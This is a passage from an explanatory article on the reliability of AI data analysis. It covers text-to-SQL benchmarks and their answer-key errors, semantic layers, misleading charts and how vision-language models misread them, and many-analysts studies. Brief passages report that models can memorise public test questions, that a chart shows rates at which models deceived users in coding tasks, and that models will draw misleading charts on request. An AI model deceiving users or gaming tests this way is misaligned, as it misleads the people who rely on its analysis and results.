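| MotherDuck | 40 | 100% on easy questions, 64% on hard ones | August 2026 |
| Ma and colleagues | 54 | 38% for the best model | March 2026 |
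| BIRD-INTERACT | Full set | 8.7% and 17.0% for GPT-5 in two settings | Early 2026 |

GPT-5.5's BIRD score of about 72.8% comes from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. People scored 92.96% on BIRD. The top score on the Spider 2.0 leaderboard is now 90.3%, while an agent running on o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024, scores 23.6%. Because progress has been so fast, the last two rows of the table are probably out of date.

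A company should not expect 90% accuracy on its own data. In December 2024 XLANG Lab published the correct results for all the Spider 2.0 questions so that teams could score themselves, which also lets teams adjust their systems until their results match. Models may also have seen test questions in training. Brown gave models the first 60% of the text of questions from the original Spider, which has been public since 2018, and the model that showed the most memorisation completed the rest almost word for word. In the same test on ClickHouse's private questions, no model did better than chance.

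ClickHouse's test has a different weakness. The correct answers came from three AI models, not from people at the company. Each model worked on every question, and any result that at least two of them shared counted as correct. All three agreed on only 51.7% of the questions, and Brown acknowledges, "We do not know how often the committee agrees on something wrong." The test also excluded the 39 questions on which all three models differed. These were probably among the harder or vaguer ones, so the 76.6% may be somewhat too high.

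### Errors in the answer keys

Reference queries written by people are not much more reliable. Jin and Zhu built an AI reviewer that checked each reference query by running small test queries, and SQL specialists then judged what it flagged. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a selected part of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public reference queries (62.8%). In each set, more than half of the faulty examples resulted from misunderstanding the data. Others had ambiguous questions or incorrect background knowledge, such as the claim that "K-12" excludes kindergarten.

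Errors in the BIRD benchmark change which system looks best. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and re-ran 16 systems. The accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. On 12 questions, CHESS's answer went from being marked wrong to being marked right when only the reference query was corrected. In 11 of those, its original query already matched the corrected reference query.

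Estimates of BIRD's error rate vary between audits. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day correction in which a different team changed 412 of the same 1,534 BIRD questions, or about 27%, whereas Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of their 100. Jin and Zhu may have been stricter about ambiguous wording, but even 27% is a lot for a test whose makers announced in 2023 that they had checked every case and fixed the errors they found. Both audits covered BIRD's public questions, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden test set. XLANG Lab updated its Spider 2.0 reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu audited, so their 62.8% figure may no longer hold.

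A query can also match the reference result by luck. One BIRD question asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the database stores lap times as text. Sorting text compares the first characters, so "11:00" comes before "2:00". The order is still correct as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes. Jin and Zhu had to add an invented eleven-minute lap to expose the fault. A dashboard with the same fault could be correct for years before it showed a wrong result.

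### Testing an agent against trusted queries

OpenAI's in-house data agent has the same problem on a larger scale. To test it, Xu and colleagues collected questions about important measures and wrote a "golden" query by hand for each. Each test sends a question to the agent, runs the SQL it writes, and compares the query and its result with the golden version. A grading model then gives a score and an explanation, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continuously during development, so developers can see early when a change makes the agent worse on a known question.

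The agent also learns from queries that employees wrote earlier. This worked badly at first because most of those queries were one-off experiments and bad examples to copy, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with the head of OpenAI's data platform engineering. The team then ranked the queries by trustworthiness, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. But a popular dashboard can still have a faulty query that everybody has got used to, and the agent would then copy the fault.

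Any company can use golden queries on a small scale. Twenty questions that managers often ask, with results that the finance team has confirmed, would be enough to show when a new model or a reorganised table breaks something. They would reveal little about how well the system answers new questions. Xu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for either kind of question.

### Semantic layers

A semantic layer is a maintained set of business measure definitions and permitted joins that queries must use. The retailer's semantic layer might define "net sales" as order amounts minus returns, excluding test orders. It might permit joining orders to customers, but not joining orders to shipments when adding up money.

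The strict way to use stored definitions is to have the model pick a measure and a grouping, such as net sales by region, from a list and have a separate program build the SQL query from those definitions. If the model picks correctly, the program produces the same correct joins every time. A looser way is to give the model a written document of definitions to read before it writes its own SQL. This is easier to set up, but nothing forces the model to follow the document.

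Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, tested the looser form. They asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database, with and without a document of about 9,000 characters that explained, for example, which of two sales tables to use and how to read the daily stock counts. On the 99 usable questions, the models scored between 45.5% and 50.5% without the document and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it. Even with the document, almost a third of the answers were wrong. Each model had one attempt and couldn't see its query results, so an agent would probably score higher in both conditions. MotherDuck, also a vendor, raised accuracy from 50% to 73% with a 450-line guide to business terms.

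The most detailed evidence on the strict form is *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026), from dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Ganz and Perigaud ran 11 questions 20 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90.0% of the time when it wrote SQL and 98.2% of the time with the semantic layer. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 84.1% to 100%.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look. Before the test, Ganz and Perigaud had a model create three extra tables so that the semantic layer could answer all 11 questions. Without them, the layer scored zero on the questions outside its scope and 72.7% overall. The extra tables also raised the score of Sonnet's own SQL from 64.5% to 90.0%, a larger gain than the semantic layer then added. Eleven questions are also very few, even when repeated, and small sets can mislead. On *ESQ-Bench*, GPT-4o's score on one tier fell from 95.8% on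 48 questions to 57.2% after the test's makers added more.

*How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same 11 questions, without a layer modelled by hand. The test comes from Bodo, another vendor. All these companies agree that models need more than a list of columns, but they disagree, mainly about whose product should supply the additional information.

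The best argument for the strict form is that the semantic layer returns an error message when it can't answer a question, whereas a model writing its own SQL outside its competence tends to return a plausible number. The error message is much better for a manager who can't check the query. However, this protects the manager only when the question falls outside the layer. If the model picks gross sales when the manager meant net sales, the query will be well built but will return the wrong measure.

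In *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), the model writes SQL and a program checks it against the definitions. The program rejects unapproved joins and counts that would include the same order twice, and it returns a list of faults for the model to fix, up to three times. It also enforces access rules, so that a regional manager's total covers only that manager's region. Across four models, no query broke the filter or access rules, partly because Pillai scored the system with the same checks it used to correct itself. A second test, on real vehicle-safety data with hand-written answers, gave similar results. With the checks, the system used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for).

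The accuracy of the final figures still depended on the model's capability. Even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse requests for measures that had no approved definition, or to ask for clarification when a question was unclear.

Other faults remain even with a semantic layer. The layer can't determine which of two conflicting sales figures for 2015 is correct, or which measure the company should have chosen. Someone also has to keep its definitions up to date, or they and everything built on them will become wrong. And a layer that defines conversion as orders divided by visits would correctly return 9.2% and 7.0% for the two months without showing that visitors had moved to their phones.

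## Charts that distort correct numbers, for human readers and for AI models

A chart can mislead even when the query behind it returned the right numbers. In *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), the American journalist Darrell Huff charted the same national income figures twice. In the second chart he cut off the lower part of the vertical axis, which made a small rise look dramatic.

Researchers have since measured how much such charts change people's conclusions. In the last few years they have run similar experiments on AI models, because companies now use models to draw and read charts.

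### Exaggerating a message and reversing it

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015), Pandey, Rall and colleagues tested four common distortions on people they recruited online. None of the four changes the data:

- A truncated axis starts above zero, so differences look larger.
- A circle can exaggerate a quantity through its area. If one value is twice another and the designer doubles the radius, the area becomes four times as large.
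- The aspect ratio is a chart's width relative to its height. Halving the width of a line chart makes every slope twice as steep.
- An inverted axis has its highest values at the bottom, so a line that should rise falls.

Truncated axes, oversized circles and altered aspect ratios exaggerate or understate a change, so readers misjudge the size of the change but not its direction. An inverted axis may lead readers to believe the opposite of what the data show. Reversal is the worse error, but a manager who knows the business may well notice it. Few managers would notice that a 4% rise looked like 40%, because nothing they already know contradicts the larger figure.

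People who saw a bar chart with a truncated axis rated the difference between the bars as greater than did people who saw the full axis. A course commentary on *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?* reports that aspect ratio had the largest effect of the four distortions, and suggests that readers find a distorted aspect ratio harder to correct for mentally than a missing zero. Since the experiment used only one pair of charts for each distortion, that ranking may partly reflect the particular charts.

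*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) collects results from two later tests that used questions with right answers. In the first, people answered 80% of questions correctly on ordinary charts and 39% on misleading ones. In the second, accuracy fell from 89% to 49%, and it varied widely by type of distortion. People got 91.5% of questions right on charts that showed quantities as areas, but only 16.1% on charts with two lines and a separate vertical axis for each.

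### Fifty against fifty-two

Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's customer satisfaction score, which is 50 in spring and 52 in summer. If the axis starts at zero, the summer bar is 4% taller. If it starts at 48, the spring bar is two units tall and the summer bar is four, so summer looks twice as good.

| Axis starts at | Height of spring bar | Height of summer bar | Summer bar compared with spring |
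|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 1.04 times as tall |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times |
| 48 | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| 49 | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| 49.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 times |

If the axis starts at s, the summer bar is (52 − s) / (50 − s) times as tall as the spring bar. As s approaches 50, the spring bar shrinks towards zero and the ratio grows without limit, so whoever sets the axis can make a two-point difference look as large as they like.

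The American statistician Edward Tufte proposed measuring this distortion with a "lie factor", the size of the change in the picture divided by the size of the change in the data. With the axis starting at 48, the bar grows by 100% and the score by 4%, so the lie factor is 25. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reproduces a more extreme real example, a Fox News chart comparing two tax rates. The higher rate was 1.13 times the lower one, but its bar was six times as tall.

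Many design guides forbid truncated axes for bar charts but allow them for line charts, reasoning that a bar shows its value by length and a line shows values by position. To test whether readers make this distinction, Correll and colleagues showed 40 people 48 charts each, with the axis starting at 0%, 25% or 50%, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Moving the start of the axis from 0% to 25% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and there was no significant difference between bars and lines.

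A second experiment, with 32 people, tested two designs meant to alert readers to the truncation. One had a visible break in the axis and the bars, and the other had bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither reliably reduced the exaggeration.

The third experiment is the most useful for judging dashboards. Before rating each chart, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars. They estimated the change about as accurately on charts with truncated axes as on charts with full axes, but rated it as more severe on the truncated ones. Printing "50" and "52" above the bars is good practice, but it probably won't cancel out the effect of starting the axis at 48.

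Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues ran five studies for *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers* (2021) and found that truncated bar charts still misled people who had been taught about truncated axes before seeing any charts. They advise designers never to truncate the axis of a bar chart.

The effect was modest, a shift of 0.36 on a five-point scale, and it came from three experiments with small samples and charts that had no real subject. A manager who has watched the same satisfaction score for three years already has a sense of what two points mean, and may be harder to mislead than a stranger looking at an unlabelled percentage. But the manager may also glance at the chart for only two seconds and be easier to mislead. It isn't clear from these experiments which is true.

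### When a truncated axis does no harm

Starting an axis at zero can mislead too. A patient whose temperature rises from 37°C to 39°C has a fever, but on a bar chart starting at zero the second bar would be only 5% taller. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures that the American magazine National Review shared on Twitter. Its axis starts at 0°F, which flattens decades of warming into a nearly level line. Zero is an arbitrary point on the Fahrenheit scale, so including it gives the reader no useful comparison.

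The axis on a chart of share prices can reasonably start above zero, because a small percentage movement can mean a large gain or loss. The same is true of the charts that factories use to monitor production, where the comparison that matters is with the expected value. Correll and colleagues therefore reject the idea that charts divide neatly into honest and dishonest ones. Whatever rule a designer follows about starting at zero, they still have to decide how large a difference should look.

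The reader's task matters as well. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, showed 122 people bar charts of invented monthly profits in two years. Each person did one of four tasks on 40 charts: comparing the gaps between two pairs of bars, estimating one gap, comparing two percentage changes, or estimating the ratio between two bars.

The geometry explains why the tasks should differ. Suppose the fictional retailer's online orders grew from 60,000 to 75,000 in a year, and its shop orders grew from 50,000 to 60,000. Online orders grew more in both number and percentage.

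| Axis starts at | Online bars grow from | Apparent online growth | Shop bars grow from | Apparent shop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 75 | 25% | 50 to 60 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 40 to 55 | 38% | 30 to 40 | 33% |
| 30,000 | 30 to 45 | 50% | 20 to 30 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 20 to 35 | 75% | 10 to 20 | 100% |

The gap between the bars is 15 for online orders and 10 for shop orders wherever the axis starts, so any of these charts correctly shows which channel added more orders. Truncating an axis usually exaggerates a difference, but starting this one above 30,000 reverses the comparison of percentage growth, making shop orders appear to have grown by a larger percentage than online orders.

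Long and Kay's results mostly follow this pattern. Truncation made almost no difference when people compared gaps. When they estimated a gap, 52% of answers were exactly right, and even the harshest truncation added only about 0.6 units of error on a scale of 100. When they compared percentage changes, truncation did no harm as long as the bars kept the true order. Where it reversed the order, as in the last row of the table, the chance of a correct answer fell by 12.5 percentage points.

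This is consistent with the earlier experiments because the studies measured different things. Long and Kay asked precise questions after practice rounds with feedback, and people who take the time to measure bars can do so correctly on a truncated chart. Correll and colleagues asked for an impression, which is probably closer to what a busy reader takes from a dashboard.

Long and Kay advise against a fixed truncated axis when the designer doesn't know what the chart's readers will use it for. This is true of most dashboards, since one manager may want to know whether sales rose at all while another wants to know which region is growing fastest. One solution is a button that switches between the full and the truncated axis. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) presents an animated version.

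If a dashboard can show only one version of a chart, the ordinary variation in the data is a sensible guide for choosing the axis range. Correll and colleagues cite an experiment by Witt in which readers judged the size of effects most accurately when the axis covered about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values typically spread). If individual customers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the axis would cover 15 points. The rise from 50 to 52 would take up about 13% of the chart's height, which is visible but not dramatic.

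### How AI models read distorted charts

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. A manager can paste a chart into one and ask what it shows, and an AI analyst can look at a chart it has just drawn. Both uses assume that the model reads charts better than a hurried person does.

In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested how ten AI models read misleading charts. They plotted 800 charts from real data tables, then made a misleading version of each from the same table, with 100 pairs for each of eight distortions. The models answered the same question about both charts in a pair, such as how large the difference between two bars was, on a seven-point scale, giving more than 16,000 responses in total. The questions didn't hint that a chart might be misleading, which is how people normally ask.

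Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models. Distorted aspect ratios shifted the answers of nine and truncated axes those of seven, while three-dimensional pie charts affected only three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the least affected, with significant shifts for three of the eight distortions. Its answers pointed out the inversion in 79 of the 100 charts with an inverted axis, while those of the five open models (whose files anyone can download) never did.

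These counts are a rough measure. A statistical test can detect a consistent shift in answers even if the shift is small, and a changed answer isn't always a worse one. A model can also look robust because it reads charts badly and gives the same vague answer whether or not a chart is distorted.

The same team dealt with some of these problems in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026). They calculated the correct answer to each question from the data table, and then a deception score:

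deception score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the plain chart)

The error is the distance between the model's answer and the correct one on the seven-point scale. Suppose the correct answer is 6, "moderate increase". If a model answers 6 for the plain chart and 2, "moderate decrease", for the inverted one, the pair contributes 4 − 0 = 4. If it answers 2 for both, the pair contributes 4 − 4 = 0, because the distortion did not increase the error.

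Across ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest (best) score, 0.099, and the open model Qwen3-VL 8B had the highest, 0.638. Errors also varied widely by type of distortion. For GPT-4o, truncated axes added an average error of 0.38 points and inverted axes added 1.97. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error barely changed with truncated axes and rose by only 0.18 with inverted ones. Using a larger model didn't reliably help, since Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.621, almost as badly as the 8B version.

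Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4% accuracy, about the same as random guessing (25.6%). Their accuracy on ordinary charts was on average 23.8 percentage points higher. On the two tests that people had also taken, the models scored 24% and 22% on misleading charts, while people scored 39% and 49%.

Some of the models' correct answers may not have come from the charts. Forty-two of the misleading charts were real, on subjects such as gun violence and COVID-19, and the models did better on these. Tonglet and colleagues picked 22 questions about these charts that someone could answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% right with the chart and 50% right without it. General knowledge would be little use with a company's sales figures from last week.

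Newer models read charts much better, but they are still much less accurate on misleading charts than on ordinary ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 19 models, scored 39.9% on misleading charts and 71.8% on ordinary ones. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 55.9% and 89.5%. Both scores rose by around 17 points, so the gap stayed above 30 points. Models from late 2026 are stronger still and may well have narrowed it.

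### Protecting the models

Tonglet and colleagues tried six ways to make models more resistant to distorted charts without retraining them. The simplest was a warning in the prompt that named and described the distortion, which a real user would seldom know enough to write. Even so, the gains were at most 4.9 points and not statistically significant. People who learn about truncated axes before seeing a chart can still be misled too, though the reasons may be quite different in a model.

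Adding information to the prompt didn't work much better. Tonglet and colleagues had the models extract the axis labels or the underlying data table from the chart, then answer with both the chart and the extracted text in the prompt. The models tended to rely on the chart and ignore the table.

Two methods that replaced the misleading chart did help. In the first, the model copied the chart's values into a table, and a text-only model answered from the table alone. In the second, the text-only model wrote code to redraw the chart from the table with a standard plotting program, and the original model answered from the new chart. Tonglet and colleagues tested both methods on three open models of moderate size.

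| Model and type of chart | Original chart | Table only | Redrawn chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, misleading charts | 22.4% | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, ordinary charts | 48.4% | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| Ovis1.6 9B, misleading charts | 24.5% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Ovis1.6 9B, ordinary charts | 56.5% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| InternVL2.5 8B, misleading charts | 23.8% | 44.1% | 25.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B, ordinary charts | 57.3% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

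The table-only method raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 points but lowered it on ordinary charts by 5 to 9, because the models sometimes copied values wrongly. A company whose charts are mostly ordinary could therefore lose accuracy overall. If 90% of its charts were ordinary, Ovis1.6's overall accuracy would fall from about 53.3% to 46.8%. Redrawing the charts reduced accuracy on ordinary charts by less, but barely helped InternVL2.5.

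Both methods depend on reading the values correctly, which the distortion itself can prevent. InternVL2.5 extracted a correct table from 81% of charts with truncated axes, 15% of charts with inverted axes and none of the charts with two vertical axes. The methods also didn't protect GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, when Tonglet and colleagues tested them on it. The table-only method lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on ordinary ones, because it passed the question to a much weaker text model. Redrawing the charts made little difference.

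Mahbub and colleagues' protection from 2026 keeps the original chart. One model first writes a structured description of the chart, including its data values, the range of each axis and the direction in which it runs. The model then answers the question with both the description and the picture. The prompt never mentions deception. This lowered the deception score of eight of the ten models:

| Model | Deception score before | Deception score after |
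|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 2B got slightly worse. Mahbub and colleagues examined 50 examples and found that Flash sometimes wrote wrong values in the description, and sometimes correctly noted that the axis was inverted but then answered as if it were not. Even with the protection, inverted axes remained a serious problem for GPT-4o, which scored 1.35.

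These methods recover data from a picture, which someone checking their own company's dashboard rarely needs to do, because the data are in the database. When a chart looks surprising, a person or an AI checker can get the table of numbers directly and avoid the copying errors that limited these methods. Tonglet and colleagues note, though, that if someone has picked only the favourable months, the table will contain only those months too.

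### Charts that models draw

An AI analyst usually draws a chart by writing code for a plotting program, and the program's defaults prevent some distortions. Matplotlib, a widely used program, starts bar charts at zero and doesn't invert an axis unless the code overrides those defaults. It fits the axis of a line chart to the data, so the axis usually starts above zero. But a model can override any default, and *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet et al., 2026) showed that models can produce misleading charts on request. People who saw such charts answered 71.9% of questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for people who saw accurate ones.

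People could always draw such a chart by hand to mislead others, and the model makes it quicker. A more ordinary risk is that a manager who doesn't mean to deceive anyone asks for a chart that "makes the improvement clear." Starting the axis at 48 is a natural way to do that.

A well-known recent example of badly scaled bars appeared in OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One chart compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than the bar for o3, an older model that scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%.

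A second chart showed how often models deceived users in coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's was labeled 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. The GPT-5 label was also wrong, since OpenAI's written announcement gave the rate as 16.5%.

A truncated axis can't explain these faults, because a larger value gets a taller bar wherever the axis starts. No starting point could make the bar for 52.8 taller than the bar for 69.1, or make the bars for 69.1 and 30.8 the same height. A plotting program working from those numbers wouldn't produce such bars either. Most likely, a person or a model set the heights separately from the labels, much as a headline figure can be typed into a mock-up.

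Nobody outside OpenAI established that GPT-5 drew the charts, though many viewers joked that it had. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the episode a "mega chart screwup" and later blamed human error by tired staff working late. That explanation doesn't rule out an AI-made draft that nobody checked. So the case is evidence that a well-resourced company can show faulty charts to a huge audience, but not of how well AI draws charts.

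A reader can catch this kind of fault in a few seconds by checking that the bars rank in the same order by height as by labeled value. A truncated axis preserves that order, so the reader can also compare a ratio. If one bar is twice as tall as another, its labeled value should be about twice as large.

### Visualization mirages and their tests

Some charts mislead even though every axis starts at zero and every bar has the right height. McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, describe a visualization mirage as a chart that seems at first glance to support a message, although a closer look at the chart, data or analysis would cast serious doubt on that message. A blank or obviously broken chart is not a mirage, because readers are unlikely to believe it.

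Their main example uses a public dataset of country statistics to ask how the world's energy use changed between 2000 and 2012. A chart of total energy use shows a sharp fall in 2012 because the file has far fewer records for that year than for earlier ones, though an analyst might credit environmental policies. The obvious correction is to plot the average per country, but that shows a sharp rise, because the only countries with 2012 figures are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than other countries in every year.

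An invented example shows how both charts can be wrong at once. Suppose two rich countries use 10 units of energy each and eight poorer ones use 1 unit each, so the total is 28 and the average is 2.8. The next year, every country uses the same amount, but only the rich countries have reported. The charted total falls 29% to 20, and the charted average more than triples to 10. Counting the records behind each point would show that eight countries are missing.

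McNutt and colleagues found another mirage in the same data. From 2000 to 2011, world energy use rose by 30% and life expectancy by only 4%. With 2012 removed, the two lines on the chart seem to rise together because each has its own axis, and the axis for life expectancy starts at 55. The chart also suggests a worldwide trend, when much of the growth in energy use came from China.

To find mirages automatically, they adapted metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. An ordinary software test compares a program's output with a known right answer, but a new chart has no known right answer. A metamorphic test instead changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the output shows that effect. A chart is suspect if a trivial change to the data or design makes it look very different, or if an important change makes no visible difference.

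The retailer can illustrate both. Suppose a bar chart compares the average order value in the north and the south on one day:

| Region | Orders | Average |
|---|---|---|
| North | $40, $45, $50, $60, $805 | $200 |
| South | $90, $100, $110, $120, $130 | $110 |

The chart has a tall bar for the north, and a manager might conclude that northern customers spend nearly twice as much as southern ones. One way to test this is to remove one order at a time and redraw the chart. Without the $805 order, the northern average falls to about $49, less than half the southern average. Removing any single southern order moves that region's average by $5 at most. The north's lead depends on one order, which may be a typing error or a real purchase by a very good customer.

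Suppose the test duplicates every row, as a faulty join might. The averages stay the same, so the chart doesn't show the double counting.

McNutt and colleagues report that their tests reliably identified mirages in a range of chart types, using little prior knowledge of the data. Tableau Research describes its code for the project, *Visualization Linting*, as a proof of concept. It shows how a tool might present the results. The user supplies the data and a chart specification, which is a text description of what the chart plots and how. The program runs its tests and lists the outcomes under the chart, with failures in red. A failure suggests an error in the data or design that is worth investigating, but a good chart could also fail.

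The approach suits AI-built dashboards better than newspaper charts because it needs the data and the chart's specification, and the AI analyst has both. The analyst could run these tests before showing anyone the chart, but they can't detect a wrong choice of measure, such as orders placed instead of sales after returns.

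## Twenty-nine teams, one football dataset and different conclusions

A dashboard can have a correct query and an accurate chart and still give an answer that another competent analyst would not have reached. To find out how often this happens, researchers run many-analysts studies, in which they give independent analysts the same data and question and compare the answers. The analysts in the studies below were people, most of them academics, so the results give an idea of how much careful humans disagree when no AI system is involved.

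### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The dataset covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. Each of its 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and recorded how many matches they had shared over the player's career and how many red cards the referee had given him. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

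Each team chose its own method, then commented on other teams' methods without seeing any results. Teams could change their methods before submitting a final answer.

Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, nine found no significant difference, and none found a significant difference in the other direction. A difference is usually called significant when one at least as large would appear less than 5% of the time if skin tone and red cards were unrelated.

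Silberzahn and colleagues converted every estimate to an odds ratio. The odds of a red card are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and the ratio here is the odds for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If a player with very light skin gets four red cards per 1,000 matches, the lowest estimate implies 3.6 for a player with very dark skin, the median implies 5.2 and the highest implies 11.6.

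Most of the teams' estimates were closer together than that range suggests. The middle half were between 1.21 and 1.39. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely uncertain. The 95% interval for 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66, so the team with the largest estimate was one of the nine that found no significant effect.

The twenty-to-nine count is also misleading. One team estimated 1.28 with a wide interval and counts as finding no effect, while another estimated 1.03 with a narrow interval and counts as finding one. A reader who saw only "significant" and "not significant" would not know that the first team had the larger estimate.

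### How the choices changed the answer

Every team allowed for the number of matches. Beyond that, they used 21 different combinations of control variables, which are factors an analyst holds constant to make a comparison fair. The player's position was the only one of these variables that more than half the teams used.

A hypothetical example shows what controlling for position does. Suppose defenders get six red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get two, whatever their skin tone. Dark-skinned players play 3,000 matches in defence and 1,000 as forwards, so they get 20 cards. Light-skinned players play 1,000 in defence and 3,000 as forwards, so they get 12. Dark-skinned players then get 67% more cards, even though referees treat players in the same position identically.

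Whether to control for position depends on the question. Comparing 20 with 12 shows which players get more red cards. A test for referee bias should compare players in the same position, and ideally players who commit the same fouls, which the dataset did not record. The question the teams received allows either reading. A company comparing men's and women's pay has a similar choice between the gap in average pay and the gap within grades. The gap within grades leaves out any unfairness in promotions.

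Ten teams used more doubtful controls, a player's club or league. The dataset gave only his club and league when the data were collected, but he could have received his red cards years earlier at another club. One team's leader found that these controls may have caused some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without them, then let each team decide which version to keep. One co-author, D. Molden, objected that using these controls was a major mistake rather than a defensible choice, because 150 to 200 players per league move each year.

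The same mistake is easy to make with company databases. If a customer table holds only each customer's current region, a five-year chart of regional sales will count old orders in the wrong region whenever a customer has moved.

Estimates also varied with the statistical model. The median was 1.21 among the six teams that used linear models, 1.34 among the 15 that used logistic models (designed for yes-or-no outcomes) and 1.36 among the six that used Poisson models (designed for counts). Teams also differed in how they handled the same players and referees appearing in many rows. Two teams that did not account for this reported 95% intervals of 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72. The intervals are so narrow that each result looks almost certain, but they can't both be right. An AI analyst that treats ten orders from one customer as if they came from ten customers will overstate its certainty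 in the same way.

### Expertise and prior belief

Differences in skill did not explain the spread in estimates. Silberzahn and colleagues compared nine teams that had more statistical expertise with the rest. The median estimate was 1.39 in the expert group and 1.30 in the other, and the estimates were about equally scattered in both. Analysts' ratings of each other's methods did not predict the estimates either.

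There is also little sign that teams found what their leaders expected. The correlation between a leader's initial belief and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. But with 29 teams, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so initial beliefs may have had some influence. Leaders changed their minds after seeing their own results, and by the final report the correlation between their beliefs and their teams' estimates was 0.43.

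These analysts had little reason to want a particular answer. They knew that others would see their work, and their place in the project did not depend on a significant result. An analyst whose manager hopes to hear that a promotion worked has more reason to favor one answer.

After the teams had discussed all the results, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown. Far fewer attributed it to referee bias.

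### When analysts also choose the measure

Managers' questions usually leave more undefined than the football question did. The twenty-nine teams did not have to decide what a red card was, but to answer "Are our most important customers less happy than they used to be?", somebody first has to define "important" and "happy".

In the closest experiment to this, *Same data, different conclusions* (2021), Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues gave analysts 7,975 comments from Edge, an invitation-only online forum for scientific debate. The analysts tested the hypotheses that higher-status people are more verbose and that a woman participates more actively when more women are in the discussion.

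The analysts had to decide how to measure status and verbosity. Of the 15 who tested the first hypothesis, seven used academic job rank for status. Others used citations, the rank of the person's university or a mixture. For verbosity, some counted words or characters, and others counted comments per year or the number of conversations a person joined. The number of data points also varied, ranging from 36 to 7,975 for the hypothesis about women, partly because some analysts treated each conversation as one observation and others treated each comment as one.

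| Hypothesis | Significant support | Weak support | Weak evidence against | Significant evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher status, more verbose | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| More women present, more participation | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The table leaves out one analyst whose method gave no direction for the effect. It includes only analyses that reviewers could reproduce and in which they found no errors. Even so, on each hypothesis, three of these analysts found significant evidence for the opposite of what others found.

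Reversals are probably less common elsewhere, because Schweinsberg and colleagues started with 11 hypotheses and picked two on which a pilot group had disagreed especially widely. However, the pilot group agreed little on any of the 11.

They then combined the analysts' choices in every way that made sense and ran all the combinations. No single choice explained more than about 5% of the variation in the results, and no pair explained more than 12%. This makes it hard for a manager to test a report by changing one thing, such as the measure, because the result depends on many choices together. Running all the combinations still gave a clearer picture than any one analyst could. The results for status were spread roughly evenly around zero, which suggests a tiny effect or none, while most of the results for women's participation were positive.

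### Seventy-three teams on immigration

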